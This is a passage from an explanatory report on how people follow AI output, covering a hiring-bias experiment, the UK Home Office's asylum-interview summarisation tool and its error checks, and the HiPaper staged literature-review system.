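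Every participant did one task without AI, one with neutral recommendations, and others with moderately and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and based the moderate bias on preferences that real language models had shown. For high-status jobs with white and Black applicants, for instance, 83.5 per cent of the moderately biased recommendations favoured white applicants. All of the severely biased recommendations favoured one group. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

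People chose white and other applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were biased, they chose applicants from the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. Their choices followed the direction and strength of the bias, whether or not that bias matched a stereotype. Experience of hiring or using AI made no measurable difference.

Following the AI may have felt harmless because the applicants were so similar. Picking one of two equally good people on the AI's advice is not an obvious mistake, and the discrimination becomes visible only across many choices. A reviewer who looks at one record at a time would also struggle to notice that a model favoured papers from certain countries or journals. Telling reviewers to check each verdict carefully would not solve this, so someone needs to examine the pattern across all the verdicts.

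Taking an implicit association test before choosing applicants seemed to help. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely a person links two ideas, in this case race and status. Participants who took it chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype 13 per cent more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. But choosing these applicants more often is different from relying less on the AI, because when the AI favoured them, it would have meant following its recommendations more.

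People's opinions of the recommendations also mattered, but a low opinion did not reliably protect them from biased recommendations. Some still influenced participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI summaries in asylum decisions, where the consequences are far more serious. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool shortens interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide claims. What the summary emphasises or leaves out can influence the decision, even though the tool doesn't recommend one.

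The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used an AI tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent. The times came from officials' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

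Specialists checked every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 officials answered the survey. Of these, 77 per cent found that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but 23 per cent (about six people) were not fully confident in it. The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the trial simple, and some officials said this limited the time they saved.

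Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tool. This is reassuring about the summaries officials received, but specialists had already removed the ones they judged faulty, so the trial could not show whether officials would have caught those errors themselves. The 23 minutes also excludes the time specialists spent checking.

To explore overreliance, the Home Office interviewed 11 officials. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the product-review experiment on AI summaries suggested. A stronger test would have been to leave known errors in summaries of practice cases and count how many officials noticed them.

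Officials throughout the asylum system have used the tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October. Using ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests, Open Rights Group, a digital-rights nonprofit that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, found that specialists had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that error rates in sample checks were higher than in the trial. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 per cent) failed. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The rise from 9 per cent in the trial does not prove that the tool has become worse, because the checkers may have used a different standard.

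The main safeguard is that an official makes every decision, which the minister Alex Norris described as the "Human in the Loop" principle in a parliamentary answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). This prevents the tool from deciding a claim alone, but it doesn't protect against an official trusting a summary that leaves out something important. Checking the transcript would, but officials have less reason to do that if the summary is meant to save them reading time.

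Claimants are well placed to notice errors about their own lives, but Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them when it uses AI to summarise their case. Illingworth adds that claimants can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary.

The UK's borders inspectorate may examine the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning its inspections for the following year. The Home Office told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate records and policy information, and that it would publish updated evaluations.

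### Accepting and refusing AI output in stages

An AI tool can ask the user for several small decisions instead of presenting one finished result. HiPaper, a literature-review system that Jia and colleagues published in November 2026, does this in three stages. When a user enters a search, the AI suggests more keywords, and the user can accept or refuse each one. The AI then groups the papers it finds by subject, and the user dismisses papers or adds them to one of three collections called Knowledge Pockets. Finally, the user chooses papers from these collections for the AI to compare and answer questions about. The AI's citations show the supporting text when the user points at them.

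When users review the AI's suggestions at each stage, they can correct mistakes before those mistakes affect later stages. Someone who refuses a misleading keyword, for example, will not have to sort through the irrelevant papers it would have found. But a choice at one stage also limits what the user can see at the next. If the AI never suggests a useful keyword, the user may never find the papers it would have led to, however carefully they select from the others. HiPaper shows its two generated summaries under the heading "Abstract" by default, so a user may select or dismiss a paper without having read the paper's actual abstract.

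Jia and colleagues tested HiPaper with 14 doctoral students in computing. Each student had up to 25 minutes to find three themes in a familiar topic and choose two or three papers for each theme, and did the same for an unfamiliar topic.

| Average rating | Familiar topic | Unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|
| Support for searching and discovery (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the AI features (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.24 |
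| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 5.21 |
| Workload | 4.79 | 5.19 |

Of several comparisons, only the difference in searching and discovery was statistically significant (p = 0.035). HiPaper scored 74 out of 100 for overall usability. In the logs, students appeared to move more directly from a group of papers to a collection when they knew the topic, and to spend longer exploring the groups when they did not. These patterns are less certain because the researchers lost three sets of logs.

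These measures can show that the students found HiPaper usable, felt in control and worked differently on familiar and unfamiliar topics, but not that accepting and refusing output in stages led to better choices. That is because every student used HiPaper for both tasks and the researchers did not assess the quality of the results. A count of refused keywords would not show this either, since a student can refuse a good suggestion or accept a bad one. Judging the refusals would require finding out which papers each keyword would have added and whether the student needed them.
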